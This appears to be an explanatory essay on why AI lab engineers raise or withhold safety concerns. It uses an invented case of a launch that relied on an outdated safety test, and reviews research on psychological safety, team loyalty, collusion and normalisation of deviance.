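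Team norms affect what people notice, as the habit of second reading did in the invented case. Habits can also narrow attention. One participant said her company's internal ethics tools covered specific questions, such as whether a system used protected demographic information, more than wider effects on society. The game's random cards broadened attention. A card reading "Random Crashes" prompted one man to tell his teammates that he had once worked on a robot that killed its operator. They worked on physical systems and often discussed safety, yet he had never mentioned it to them. Perhaps nobody had discouraged him, and their discussions had just never prompted the story.

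People who notice a problem ask whether it is theirs to raise. One participant left ethical issues to a specialist committee and a designated teammate, saying "we have people that do that". Another felt that a concern had to be "significant enough" before she would start a conversation about it. Some engineers dismissed possible harms as edge cases that would never happen. Widder and colleagues point out that calling a concern "out of scope" is a soft way to end a discussion, because nobody has to claim that the concern is wrong. In a team with a high threshold for raising problems, a second reader might well decide that a three-week-old version number isn't worth raising.

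Participants described mostly small, social consequences of raising concerns. One woman had heard that she was "too negative at work", so she was trying to be a "team player" and save her disagreements for the matters she felt most strongly about. Another participant said that rejecting a product idea frustrated everybody, and that it was hard to object in a large meeting while colleagues filled the chat with praise and thumbs-up symbols. Rationing objections like this makes sense for one person, but it means that the team may never hear about problems that are probably minor, and an outdated test looks like one.

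People also choose whom to tell about their concerns. One participant discussed privacy and fairness with her whole group, but talked about AI replacing workers only with colleagues she thought would be interested. A woman without an engineering background hesitated to contradict an engineer with 20 years at the company because she thought she might be wrong. In the invented case, the easiest person to tell is the friend who ran the test, but that friend also has the most reason to hope the concern doesn't matter. Raising a concern outside the company is much harder, partly because it sets loyalty to colleagues against fairness to everyone else.

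Finally, people learn from how others respond. The woman who was trying to be a team player had changed her behaviour after criticism, including from someone close to her who said she complained a lot. Discouragement can also sound kind. One participant described managers who turned down ethical work by saying "I'm trying to make your life easier, we don't need to do this." An engineer who hears this may not feel afraid, but will probably not propose the same work again.

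The sample probably leaves out the teams where speaking up is hardest. Many teams the researchers approached were reluctant to take part because their work was sensitive. The participants also mostly discussed ethical objections, which often involve disagreements about values. A wrong version number should be easier to raise because an engineer can show it to a colleague in seconds, although doing so also points to a particular person's mistake.

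### Why better-run hospital units reported more errors

Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations at Harvard, found in the 1990s that hospital units with well-regarded managers seemed to make more mistakes. Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, a summary of her 1996 paper, begins with a nurse who found a heart surgery patient connected to a bag of the wrong drug. At least six professionals had been responsible for the patient since the doctor prescribed the right drug. Edmondson wanted to know whether some units were better than others at catching such errors.

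She studied eight units in two teaching hospitals. Over six months, trained investigators looked for drug errors by reading patients' charts, visiting the units daily and collecting confidential reports from staff. The rate of errors that had caused preventable harm or could have caused harm ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per 1,000 patient days across the units. Separately, 159 nurses, doctors and pharmacists answered a survey about their unit and its nurse manager.

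Detected error rates were higher in units whose staff gave higher ratings to the nurse manager's coaching (a correlation of .74) and to the unit's performance (.76). Edmondson had expected the better units to have fewer errors. The pattern persisted when she allowed for how ill the patients were.

Her explanation was that the investigators could count only the errors they found, and staff in the better units were more willing to report theirs. If so, the quality of a unit's leadership should be more strongly related to errors that came to light because someone reported them than to errors the investigators could also find in the charts. Her data fit this prediction.

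| Staff rating of the nurse manager | Correlation with errors known only from voluntary reports | Correlation with errors also found in charts |
|---|---|---|
| Coaching | .79 | .31 |
| Setting direction | .76 | .41 |

The correlations in the last column were not statistically significant. Another researcher, who had seen neither the survey answers nor the error counts, observed all eight units and ranked them by how openly staff discussed mistakes. His ranking closely matched the error rates, with one clear exception. The nurse manager of the most open unit thought it essential not to punish people for errors, while a nurse in the most authoritarian unit who had hurt a patient said her manager made her feel "on trial".

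Eight units is a very small sample. One of the more direct measures, staff answers about whether the unit held mistakes against people, had a weaker correlation with the error rate (.44), which was not statistically significant. Edmondson also acknowledged that she couldn't separate the errors people made from the errors they revealed. She suspected that open units made fewer errors too, but she could not show this with her data.

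A low count of reported problems could mean that a team makes few mistakes or that it hides them. Suppose one evaluation team makes 40 mistakes in a year and reports 10% of them, or four, while another makes 10 and reports 80%, or eight. The more careful team then appears to be twice as bad. If their company rewards low counts, it will reward the wrong team and give the more careful one a reason to report less.

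A high count is ambiguous too, since some teams may report many mistakes only because they make many. To tell the difference, a company needs a second source of evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to speak. The charts partly served this purpose for Edmondson. At a frontier lab, someone from outside the team could reread a random sample of test logs and compare the problems they found with those the team had reported. This would catch a wrong version number, but would be less useful for judging whether the test was a good one.

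Later surveys of nurses broadly support Edmondson's explanation. In PSNet's *Do leadership style, unit climate, and safety climate contribute to safe medication* (2017), nurses' willingness to report medication errors was associated with believing they would not be punished. PSNet's *A study of error reporting by nurses* (2023) summarises a survey of more than 650 nurses and nurse managers that linked speaking up to psychological safety, safety climate and inclusive managers. In *Work Environment and Error Reporting by Nurses*, psychological safety mediated the relationship between having an inclusive manager and reporting errors.

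A manager who tries to encourage reporting may seem to be relaxing the rules. Infection Control Today's *Patient safety improves when leaders walk safety talk* describes a study, led by Hannes Leroy, of 54 Belgian nursing teams. Leroy acknowledges a conflict between enforcing safety procedures and responding constructively to errors, but argues that a good safety climate needs both. For example, the evaluation manager could insist on rerunning the outdated test, and still thank whoever noticed the problem and avoid humiliating the person who caused it.

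### Psychological safety in a furniture company

In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, Edmondson (1999) gave researchers a way to measure the idea from the hospital study. She defined psychological safety as a shared belief that a team is "safe for interpersonal risk taking", such as admitting an error or asking for help. She distinguished it from closeness, because members of a close group may be less willing to disagree. The friendship between the engineer and the colleague who ran the outdated test could therefore make the problem harder to raise.

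Edmondson surveyed 427 members of 51 teams at an American office furniture manufacturer with about 5,000 employees. The teams worked in sales, production, management and product development. Members rated statements such as "If you make a mistake on this team, it is often held against you". They also rated how often the team engaged in what Edmondson called learning behaviour, such as seeking feedback, discussing errors and experimenting. Managers outside the team who received its work separately rated its learning and performance.

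Psychological safety accounted for 63% of the variation between teams in members' ratings of their own learning behaviour, and 35% of the variation in outsiders' ratings of it. The lower figure is probably the better guide, because it doesn't rely on members to judge their own behaviour. Still, 35% is a strong relationship for a workplace survey.

The outsiders also rated teams with more psychological safety as better performers, but the relationship was no longer statistically significant once Edmondson controlled for learning behaviour. This suggests that feeling safe improves a team's work mainly by changing what its members do, so a team that felt safe but never discussed its errors would gain little.

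Psych Safety's *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* describes some of the teams Edmondson observed more closely. Members of one team, which stained wooden parts, had once responded to criticism by looking for a fault to hold against the critic. They later began thanking people who pointed out drips, and asked outsiders for a second opinion on finished parts without saying what worried them. A publications team had much the same resources as two others but scored far lower on psychological safety. One member said its leader did not want to know when things were going badly. Edmondson thought teams like this could get stuck, because members kept their worries private and so never found out whether it was safe to share them.

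The study covered one company at one point in time, so it can't show that psychological safety caused the learning. A team that has discussed its errors without anyone suffering for it will also feel safer. Edmondson thought safety and learning probably reinforce each other, and wanted researchers to study this next.

### Clear norms in software teams

Engineers also need to know what their colleagues expect of them. A new member of the evaluation team might feel safe raising a problem but not know whether people usually report a version mismatch. Lenberg and Feldt (2018), in *Psychological Safety and Norm Clarity in Software Engineering Teams*, compared psychological safety with *norm clarity*. They surveyed 217 people in 38 software teams at five organisations in Sweden, using most of Edmondson's statements to measure psychological safety. To measure norm clarity, they asked whether members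 knew what behaviour was acceptable in the team and agreed about it.

Psychological safety and clear team norms both predicted how well people thought their team performed and how satisfied they were with their jobs. Norm clarity was the stronger predictor of satisfaction, by 71%. Its 30% lead for performance could easily be chance, because the two estimates were 0.27 and 0.25 on the original scale, each with a margin of error of more than 0.1. Clear norms did not significantly strengthen or weaken the effect of psychological safety, so the two seem to contribute separately.

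A team's norms can be clear without being good. The survey measured whether people understood their team's norms but not what those norms were, so a team in which everyone knows never to delay a launch would score well. Skipping the four-day rerun would help that team keep to schedule and budget. This could raise its performance score too, because Lenberg and Feldt asked people to rate their own team on both, along with matters such as quality and productivity.

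Most of the research on software teams has similar gaps. In *Psychological Safety in Software Engineering Teams*, Manzoor, Akbar and colleagues (2026) mapped 112 studies published between 2006 and June 2026 and sorted the outcomes into four types. Some studies covered more than one type.

| Outcome | Studies with relevant evidence, out of 112 |
|---|---|
| Productivity | 67 |
| Satisfaction | 34 |
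| Innovation | 33 |
| Software quality | 25 |
| Safety, such as harm to users | No such category |

The category closest to safety is software quality, which covers speaking up and preventing errors, and Manzoor and colleagues placed seven studies in it. Catching errors early is relevant to safety, but software can be free of ordinary bugs and still help someone build a weapon. A few of the studies may have measured harm that the review didn't record separately. Even so, an AI company can learn much more from the literature as a whole about whether psychological safety goes with productive and contented teams than about whether it prevents accidents.

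Manzoor and colleagues also found little evidence about which methods of increasing psychological safety work, or how long the effects last. Researchers have reported many promising practices, including supportive leadership, regular feedback and clear roles. But not all 112 studies in the review were directly about psychological safety, because it also included studies of human factors in general. The hospital and furniture studies are old but remain some of the better evidence on how people decide whether to admit a mistake.

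### Engineers who know the risks but feel unable to act

Alessia Vlasceanu and Caroline Jay conducted in-depth interviews with AI and software engineers in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research organisations. According to the University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026), participants readily identified problems such as inaccurate outputs and unfair automated decisions. Many also described safeguards they wanted to introduce but felt unable to. The researchers call this "ethical awareness without ethical agency".

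Participants blamed box-ticking compliance procedures, commercial pressure, deadlines, and rewards that favoured speed over rigour. Vlasceanu said they worked in organisations where raising concerns damaged people's careers. She concluded that more intensive training for individual engineers would make no difference, and that companies would have to change engineers' working conditions.

The first half of that conclusion seems too strong. People who agree to an interview about ethics are likely to think about it more than their colleagues do, and may prefer to say they were thwarted than that they didn't care. Awareness in an interview may also not carry over to work, as Bappy and colleagues found when they watched developers use a coding assistant. Some engineers probably do know exactly what is wrong and feel powerless, while others haven't noticed or, like many of the people Widder and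 Nafus interviewed, don't consider it their job. The University of Manchester's announcement does not give the number of interviews, but the researchers plan to test their findings in a larger survey.

### Whether the team or the company is responsible

Vlasceanu and Jay attribute the problem to organisations, but Edmondson attributes it largely to teams. In Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*, she said that the differences between hospital units came from small groups of about four to 20 people and their doctors and nurse managers, and were "not an 'organizational culture' effect".

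Interviews are poorly suited to showing whether engineers raise or withhold safety concerns because of their company or their team. An engineer who says that "the company" punishes people for raising concerns may be describing a formal policy or one manager's reaction. The engineer may not know which, because Zohar's work suggests that most employees learn what their company wants largely through their own manager. Interviewing one person from each of many teams makes the problem worse, because researchers can't check that person's account against those of teammates or neighbouring teams.

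Widder and colleagues interviewed whole teams, including two at the same company, which allows a rough comparison. Members of the team that reviewed products for ethical problems played the game with their manager present, and one said she didn't feel that anyone was censoring themselves. On the other team, a woman said she could talk about risky subjects during the game because "your boss isn't here". Since both teams had the same employer, the difference presumably came from the teams themselves. But raising ethical problems was the first team's job and its members were mostly senior, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference was due to the manager's behaviour.

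Surveys of many teams can more clearly separate the team's influence from the company's. At one furniture company, team membership accounted for roughly 39% of the variation in individual answers about psychological safety, compared with about 3% for questions about people's own motivation. Everyone worked for the same company, so its policies alone could not explain why some teams felt so much safer than others.

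However, a study of one company cannot show how much companies differ. If every team were afraid of the chief executive, that fear would lower all the scores, and comparing teams would not reveal it. Researchers would need to survey many teams in each of many companies, as Zohar and Luria did in 36 factories. Lenberg and Feldt studied five organisations, but 20 of their 38 teams came from one of them and two others supplied only one team each. No comparable study of AI companies seems to exist.

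Until one does, it is reasonable to think that both matter, though perhaps at different stages. A team's norms probably have more influence on whether an engineer mentions the outdated test, since that takes only a short conversation with a colleague. The company has more influence on what happens afterwards, because neither the engineer nor the manager can move the launch date alone.

### When people speak up and nothing changes

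The main objection to relying on psychological safety is that people can speak freely without anyone acting on what they say, as happened with the ignition switch at General Motors. Psych Safety's reading list includes Noort, Reader and Gillespie's 2021 study of cockpit recordings from aviation accidents. The study's title ends with "Speaking-Up to Power Is Not Enough".

The card game shows the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Participants spoke freely partly because the products were imaginary and nobody would have to change anything. In earlier training sessions, one member of the ethics review team had seen people discuss hypothetical failures openly but become defensive about their own projects. A participant from another team complained that turning a good discussion into something the team could use was "a consistent issue". Widder and colleagues conclude that such games are unlikely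 to change products directly, but think they may help more slowly by showing people which colleagues share their concerns and might support them later.

Even at frontier labs, where researchers are scarce and valuable, speaking up doesn't always work. The Brookings commentary *Researchers united* points out that some have resigned after finding that they couldn't change their company's direction. Formal reporting channels and legal protection can help a concern reach someone with more authority, but they don't guarantee that the person will act on it.

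Leaders sometimes act on safety concerns, as OpenAI's reportedly did when they shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, so speaking up can work even though it has failed in other cases.

People may also stop raising concerns if nothing was done about earlier ones. Edmondson proposed that people reveal errors when they believe that the team won't reject them and that it can use the information. She tested the second belief by asking members how confident they were in their team's abilities. When she also accounted for psychological safety, this confidence helped predict outsiders' ratings of the team's learning behaviour but not members' own ratings. The evidence for the second belief is therefore mixed, and it concerns only the team's ability to do its work. An engineer may have complete confidence in the team but doubt that anyone above it will listen.

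A company that measures only psychological safety could miss this kind of silence. Suppose the engineer tells the manager about the outdated test on Wednesday morning. The manager thanks them sincerely and promises to look into it, but lets the launch go ahead on Thursday. In the next staff survey, the engineer could truthfully answer that the team does not hold mistakes against people and that it is safe to bring up problems, even though they might have decided not to bother next time.

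## When loyalty to the team protects corner-cutting

An engineer can feel safe on the team, trust the manager to act, and still say nothing about the outdated test, because the person who ran it is a friend and the whole team has been working towards Thursday. This kind of loyalty usually helps a team, because people stay late for one another and forgive honest mistakes. It can also protect corner-cutting in at least four ways. These are easy to confuse because the wrong result stays on file each time, but they differ in what would have changed the engineer's behaviour.

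| Route | What the engineer does about the outdated test | What would have changed this |
|---|---|---|
| Covering for a colleague | Keeps quiet to spare the friend who ran it | A stranger running the test |
| Breaking a rule to benefit the team | Lets the result stand so that the team meets its date | A launch date that didn't matter to the team |
| Copying colleagues | Does whatever teammates did about earlier mismatches | Teammates who had always rerun the test |
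| Shutting out outsiders | Discusses the mismatch within the team but leaves it out of the report to the safety advisory group | An advisory group that the team respected |

Copying needs the least loyalty, since a newcomer may do it just to avoid standing out.

### Covering for a colleague

*The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff* (Waytz, Dungan and Young, 2013) presents reporting a colleague as a choice between fairness and loyalty, both of which most people value. Fairness requires treating everyone the same, while loyalty requires treating one's own side better.

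In the first study, 83 people rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to report seven offences, ranging from stealing a dollar out of a tip jar to a fatal stabbing. The average rating was 5.3 if the offender was a stranger, 4.5 for a close friend and 4.3 for a close relative. People who generally put fairness above loyalty were somewhat more willing to report (a correlation of .28).

The researchers then tried to shift those priorities by having 142 people write short essays arguing either that it is more important to be just than loyal or the reverse. They then asked them about the same offences. Those who had argued for fairness scored 4.98, and those who had argued for loyalty scored 4.47. The gap was 0.7 points when the offender was a friend but only 0.1 when it was a stranger, as one would expect if loyalty mainly protects people one knows. A repeat with 151 people, which presented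 the essay and the questions as two unrelated studies, found a smaller overall gap of about 0.4.

In the final experiment, 157 online workers wrote about either fairness or loyalty among their fellow workers. They then saw a careless piece of work, supposedly by the previous participant, and said whether that person had broken the rules and whether the researchers should bar them from future studies. Their answers averaged 4.36 out of 7 in the fairness group and 3.72 in the loyalty group.

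Nobody in these experiments wrote a neutral essay, so the results can't show whether thinking about loyalty made people less willing to report or thinking about fairness made them more willing. The careless worker was also an invented stranger. In a newspaper article about the research, Waytz, Dungan and Young warned that a five-minute writing task would not cause government contractors to leak secrets. The difference in people's willingness to report friends and strangers may be more useful to an AI company than the effect of the essays. It suggests that a second reader is a weaker safeguard when they are close to the person who ran the test, at least if they have to tell someone in authority. But the questions did not offer the option of speaking to the friend, which most engineers would probably try first.

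In *The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions*, Dungan, Young and Waytz (2019) studied real decisions to report, using a 2010 survey of 42,020 US federal employees. Of these, 3,770 had seen illegal or wasteful activity in the past year, nearly all of which had started or taken place in their own work group. The researchers compared 1,312 people who had not reported it at all with 1,764 who had reported it to someone able to act.

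Employees who cared more about the public and other people's rights were more likely to have reported, with 32% higher odds for each extra point on a five-point scale. Each extra point on a four-point loyalty scale went with 12% lower odds of reporting, so an employee at the top of that scale would have roughly a third lower odds than one at the bottom.

The loyalty result is fragile, because it became only marginally significant when Dungan and colleagues controlled for how often the wrongdoing happened and how much it cost. The scale also mixes several motives. It measured how much people would worry about getting someone into trouble, harming the agency's reputation, damaging relations with co-workers or seeming disloyal. A high score could come from affection for two teammates, devotion to the agency or a dislike of being unpopular. The study therefore can't separate loyalty to the team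 from loyalty to the organisation.

Employees also answered after making their decision, so they may have adjusted their stated values to fit it. In a second study, the researchers asked 150 workers about their values first and about reporting afterwards. Loyalty and concern for others were the only factors out of 14 that predicted the workers' answers about reporting, although the study measured only intentions. When the same workers guessed what would matter most, they rated both well below protection from reprisals.

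Doubt held the federal employees back at least as much as loyalty did. Their odds of reporting were 17% lower for each extra point of worry that the problem was not serious enough or that there was not enough proof. The outdated test leaves plenty of room for doubt. An engineer could stay silent by giving a friend the benefit of the doubt, without deciding to protect the friend at the public's expense.

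### Breaking a rule to benefit the team

A person who covers for a colleague hides something that has already happened, but sometimes several people break a rule together because they all gain from it.

Weisel and Shalvi (2015), in *The collaborative roots of corruption*, studied this with a simple game in which two players each roll a die that no one else can check. Player A rolls first and types in a result. Player B sees that number, then rolls and types in a result too. If the two typed numbers match, each player earns that many euros. Otherwise, neither earns anything.

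Honest players would match about 17% of the time. In the main experiment, 20 pairs played 20 rounds each and reported a match 81.5% of the time. Half of the B players claimed to have matched their partner in every round. People who played both parts alone reported matches 55% of the time, so people lied a good deal on their own and considerably more with a partner. A repeat in Britain found similar levels, and doubling the payments made no difference.

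B players also lied when they had nothing to gain. In one version, B received one euro per round whatever happened, and only A profited from a match. Pairs still reported matches about 42% of the time.

The game resembles second reading in that one person hands over a result and another decides whether to confirm it. If the whole team wants to launch on Thursday, both the friend who ran the test and the engineer who checks it benefit from a confirmation. But the players' lies cost the researchers only money, whereas a false safety result could hurt someone.

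*Collaborative Dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) combined 123 variations of such experiments, with 10,923 participants. It scored each from 0, for honest reporting, to 100, for the most profitable lies possible. The average was about 36, so groups generally lied, but by much less than they could have.

Groups lied less when their lies took money from other participants or a charity. Scores were about 17 points lower in those experiments, which is encouraging for safety testing, where outsiders bear the risk. However, Leib and colleagues found this reduction only in tasks where group members reported at the same time, not in tasks where one person reports and the next responds, as a second reader does. Concern for the public may therefore not keep a second reader honest.

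Scores were also much lower outside the laboratory (13) than inside it (47). Other differences between the studies explain part of this gap, and most of the outside studies still used dice games or puzzles. Only two of the variations took place in everyday life, with restaurant customers who had received too much change. Even so, the 81.5% from Weisel and Shalvi's first experiment is a poor guide to how often colleagues would collude at work.

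Weisel and Shalvi thought that people were especially likely to collude when they shared the profits equally. The larger body of experiments gives little support to this, since Leib and colleagues found no significant difference between equal and unequal payments.

The players were strangers brought together by an experimenter, so their behaviour may reflect shared profit more than loyalty. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* reports a more direct test, in seven preregistered studies with 7,566 people in Britain, the United States and Mexico. The studies found no credible evidence for earlier suggestions that feeling committed to another person makes people less honest. The estimated increase in the odds of dishonesty was 8%, with a margin of error that included zero. Promising to be honest seemed to reduce the odds by about a fifth, but this benefit almost disappeared among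 people who were also committed to another participant. It is therefore possible that personal ties weaken the effect of a rule without making people want to cheat.

Insecure members may be more tempted than devoted ones to act unethically for the team. For *Unethical for the Sake of the Group* (2015), Thau, Derfler-Rozin and colleagues surveyed employees twice. Those who felt at risk of exclusion from their workgroup did more unethical things on its behalf, but only if they had a strong need to belong. A laboratory experiment showed the same pattern. In the experiment, the threat of exclusion did not lead people to cheat more for themselves, so it had not simply made them less honest.

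If this applies to AI teams, an engineer's standing in the team matters as much as their affection for it. Someone who joined a few months ago and badly wants to stay, but is unsure whether colleagues like them, might leave the old result in place to prove they are a team player. A popular colleague with five years on the team would risk less by asking for a rerun.

### Copying colleagues

People also take their standards from those around them. Leib and colleagues studied this in repeated die games where both partners earned the same amount. When the first player reported a six in every round, 68% of second players claimed a match in every round, compared with 26% when the first player was less blatant. Lying also increased as the rounds went on. Players usually could not choose their partners, so most of the similarity between partners must have developed during the game.

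In a real workplace, similar behaviour among colleagues is much harder to interpret. If one branch of a firm has several dishonest employees, they may have influenced each other, or dishonest people may have chosen to work together. The University of Kentucky's *Gatton Prof Finds Financial Fraud Can Be Contagious* quotes William Gerken, who calls the second possibility the "birds of a feather" explanation. Everyone in the branch may also have the same tempting bonus scheme. A simple correlation between a person's conduct and their colleagues' would appear in all three cases.

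Dimmock, Gerken and Graham (2018), in *Is Fraud Contagious?*, avoided this problem by studying mergers between US financial advisory firms, because a merger can give advisers new colleagues they didn't choose. Suppose a firm with offices in Atlanta and Boston buys another firm with offices in both cities, and the offices in each city combine. The newcomers in Atlanta have a history of misconduct, while those in Boston have a clean record. The researchers ask whether the buyer's original Atlanta advisers commit more misconduct after the merger than its original Boston advisers.

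Both sets of advisers shared an employer both before and after the merger, so the firm's pay scheme, general ethics and reasons for merging can't explain a difference between them. Dimmock and colleagues measured the newcomers' misconduct before the merger and the original advisers' misconduct afterwards. This avoids having to work out who influenced whom when two colleagues behave alike in the same year.

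Advisers were 37% more likely to commit misconduct if their new colleagues had a history of it, but the base rate was low. In an earlier version of the study, which covered 483 mergers, Dimmock, Gerken and Graham (2015) reported that 1.8% of advisers committed fraud in the three years after a merger. A 37% rise would bring that rate to about 2.5%, so the great majority of advisers whose new colleagues had a history of misconduct had no recorded misconduct themselves.

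In the earlier version, the researchers also randomly reassigned advisers to offices within their merged firm 5,000 times, and never got an effect even half as large as the real one. Leaving supervisors out of the analysis hardly changed the result. This complements Zohar's work on managers by suggesting that people on the same level can change each other's conduct without the boss setting the example. There was weaker evidence that advisers of similar age or the same ethnicity influenced each other more, and that the larger of two merging offices had more effect on the smaller.

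The design still relies on the assumption that firms don't merge because of something about particular offices that also affects misconduct. "Misconduct" here means customer complaints that were neither dismissed nor withdrawn, so it excludes anything customers missed. The study also can't show whether advisers learned from each other how to cheat without being caught or came to see cheating as normal. The second possibility is more relevant to AI teams, since nobody needs special skill to leave an old test result on file. Most important, a dishonest adviser usually profits at a client's expense, so although the study is strong evidence that bad conduct spreads between co-workers, it isn't evidence that loyalty spreads it.

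Frontier labs often reorganise their teams. The merger study suggests that some careful engineers would become less careful if a lab merged its evaluation team with one that had always accepted results from slightly older models. It is less clear whether the careful engineers would improve the others. *How One Bad Employee Can Corrupt a Whole Team*, an American Association for Physician Leadership article by members of the study's research team, says that co-workers seem to learn bad behaviour more easily than good.

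### Shutting out outsiders

Members of a team can discuss a problem openly among themselves and still keep it from everyone else. For *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering*, Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic (2022) interviewed eight people about how they look for dangers in AI systems before something goes wrong. One, a systems engineer, was frustrated that other engineers might not share all the details with a safety team because they thought the systems engineers were not "technical enough".

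Another participant said that everyone at work was expected to think about safety, then mentioned that a designer on the team was usually left out of those conversations "because he doesn't have AI in his title".

This evidence is thin because it consists of two remarks from a small study. The interviews show that engineers sometimes treat safety colleagues as outsiders, but not how often or with what consequences. The first remark is one person's hedged complaint about being treated this way. The researchers had approached 37 people and suspected that the subject was too sensitive for many of them. They also conducted the interviews before most frontier labs had published safety frameworks.

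An engineer may withhold details for reasons other than loyalty, such as a sincere belief that a central safety group will misunderstand a technical point and order four days of useless work. Loyalty makes it easier to act on that belief, because the engineer is sparing the whole team a nuisance and nobody on the team objects.

In the invented case, the engineer might mention the version number at the team's Wednesday meeting. Everyone discusses it openly, the friend apologises, and two people run a quick check that looks fine. They then send the advisory group a summary saying that the model passed. Nothing in the summary is false, and the technical judgement may well be right. But the advisory group has the authority to decide whether the old test covers the new model, and nobody tells it that the question came up.

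A team like this could still score very well on psychological safety, since its members discuss mistakes without fear.

Companies can give teams other reasons to keep problems to themselves. Martelaro and colleagues report that some organisations had been discouraged from looking for hazards, because knowing about a danger makes it harder to deny responsibility later. One participant had worked at a company that took the opposite approach. Employees there could submit papers on possible failures and received a bonus if a failure they had described later happened. This scheme rewards people for recording problems where outsiders can see them, but it pays nothing for a warning that prevents the failure.

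### Loyalty as a reason to object

There is also a serious case for loyalty, despite the problems described so far. People who care little about a team have little reason to put up with the unpleasantness of improving it.

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that when an organisation gets worse, its members can leave or complain. Those who care most about quality are often the first to leave, so the organisation loses the people who would have complained most effectively. Loyalty delays their departure and gives them a reason to try complaining first. Hirschman thought a complaint carries more weight from someone who might leave, so he did not think loyal people should promise to stay.

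Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic only partly fits Hirschman's account, because he objected to the whole industry rather than to a decline at his own company. Pamela Mishkin's advice to use leverage from the inside is closer to it. Hirschman also recognised that some loyal members don't notice a decline, so their loyalty won't make them complain about it.

In 2008, the psychologist Dominic Packer argued that members who identify strongly with a group usually follow its norms but will openly oppose a norm they believe is harming the group. He thought members who identify weakly are more likely to keep quiet or drift away. Experiments he and Alison Chasteen published in 2010 supported this. Strongly identified members were more willing to dissent when they were thinking about harm to the group.

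Loyalty leads people to object only when the harm falls on their group, which is a problem for AI safety because an outdated test mainly endangers strangers. On Packer's account, a devoted member of the evaluation team might say nothing about a remote danger to the public, yet object strongly after thinking about what would happen to the team if a journalist found the log. The engineer could therefore point out the risk to the team, since "If this comes out in March, it's our names on the report" may persuade loyal colleagues who would not respond to an appeal to humanity.

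Strong teams can also have strict norms. In the factories Zohar and Luria studied, most groups whose safety climate differed sharply from the company's were reportedly more careful than the company. A loyal newcomer to such a team would presumably learn to be careful too.

Hildreth, Gino and Bazerman (2016) report in *Blind loyalty?* that loyalty can reduce cheating. In nine studies, people prompted to think about loyalty cheated less than others. In a typical task, three people met as a group, then each solved number puzzles alone and reported their own score. Higher scores earned the group more money, so a member could help the others by inflating theirs. Hildreth and colleagues suggest that pledging loyalty makes people think about ethics in general. When competition between groups was strong, however, loyal members cheated more than others.

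That reversal would matter a great deal to companies that see themselves as racing one another, but the paper calls for more caution than the other experiments. *About 'Many Co-Authors'*, by Bazerman, Minson and colleagues, recounts that Harvard placed Francesca Gino, one of the paper's three authors, on administrative leave in June 2023 after an 18-month investigation and asked journals to retract four of her articles over concerns about data tampering. She denied wrongdoing and sued the university. *Blind loyalty?* is not one of the four, and doubts about other papers do not show that its data are wrong. Still, its findings are best treated as a hypothesis until independent researchers have repeated the studies. The comparisons described above from Leib and colleagues' review do not depend on it, because they left these data out of that part of their analysis.

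Waytz and colleagues point out that people can be loyal to groups of very different sizes, from a few friends to society as a whole. An employee who reports wrongdoing may believe that doing so is loyal to the company. Van Houwelingen, Bobocel and Okimoto (2025) similarly argue that whistleblowers often have to choose between a narrow loyalty and a wider one. In their research, the decision depended on how abstractly people thought about the situation. They suggest that employers could remove some barriers to reporting by drawing attention to the larger groups employees belong to.

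In the invented case, the engineer's wider loyalty would probably be to the company, since all its staff would suffer if the model caused harm. That loyalty could help an organisation-wide commitment compete with a team norm on roughly equal terms, but not if it were mainly a desire to beat a rival.

### When loyalty hides a problem and when it exposes one

Whether loyalty to the team supports or undermines safety therefore seems to depend on conditions that vary between teams, and sometimes within one team over a few days. Researchers have tested some of these conditions much better than others, and none of the tests below involved AI engineers.

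| Condition | Likely effect of loyalty | How well tested |
|---|---|---|
| The person at fault is a close friend | Hides the problem | Experiments, mostly with imagined offences |
| The team profits together from a false report | Hides it | Many games for money, with much less lying outside the laboratory |
| A member who badly wants to belong fears exclusion | Hides it | One workplace survey and one experiment |
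| New colleagues have a record of misconduct | Hides it, if loyalty plays any part | A strong field study of misconduct, which did not measure loyalty |
| The team looks down on the central safety group | Hides it from people outside the team | Untested, and based on a few interview remarks |
| The team is competing hard with a rival | Hides it | Tested only in *Blind loyalty?* |
| Members believe the shortcut will hurt the team | Exposes it | Experiments on dissent, not on safety work |
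| The team's own norm is stricter than the company's | Exposes it | Untested, though factory surveys suggest that such teams exist |
| Members feel they belong to a wider group that the problem would harm | Exposes it | Some recent experiments on whistleblowing |

The invented case meets several of these conditions. The person at fault is a friend and the whole team wants to launch, which favours silence. But the log will still exist in March and the team's names are on the report, which favours speaking up. The research doesn't show how an engineer would weigh these pressures. Even if everyone can see the log, loyal objection may not be enough to stop a launch. In 1986, engineers argued against launching the space shuttle Challenger, and it was launched anyway.

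In nearly all these studies, people have to choose between protecting a colleague and reporting them. At work, the colleague can often report the mistake themselves. The engineer could show the friend the log on Tuesday evening and offer to go with them to the manager the next morning. The friend would then get credit for owning up, and the engineer would not have betrayed anyone. In *Scientific American*, Leib suggests that managers should forgive people for their part in wrongdoing when they come forward. The same policy should make it easier to admit an honest mistake. She also suggests zero tolerance of small deceits, which could discourage the friend from owning up if they couldn't tell whether the manager would see a three-week-old version number as a slip or a lie.

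## How repeated shortcuts become a team's normal practice

The friend who ran the outdated test might not think they have anything to own up to. If the team has launched on slightly old results several times without anything bad happening, relying on results from a three-week-old version may seem normal. Colleagues then have no reason to cover for the friend, because they don't think the friend did anything wrong.

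The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term *normalisation of deviance* for the process by which a group comes to see repeated departures from a safety standard as acceptable. In the invented lab, this could happen over four launches. The team's original rule is to test the exact version the company will release.

| Launch | Age of the tested version | The team's explanation | Increase since the previous launch |
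|---|---|---|---|
| January | 2 days | Only the formatting of answers has changed | 2 days |
| March | 7 days | A quick check on a few questions gives the same score | 5 days |
| June | 13 days | The March launch went fine with an older test | 6 days |
| September | 21 days | Everyone knows small updates don't affect this test | 8 days |

Each increase looks minor beside the last one, and only a comparison with the original rule shows how far the team has moved. The explanations change too. The first two are about the model, the third is about the team's own history, and the fourth is just something everyone believes.

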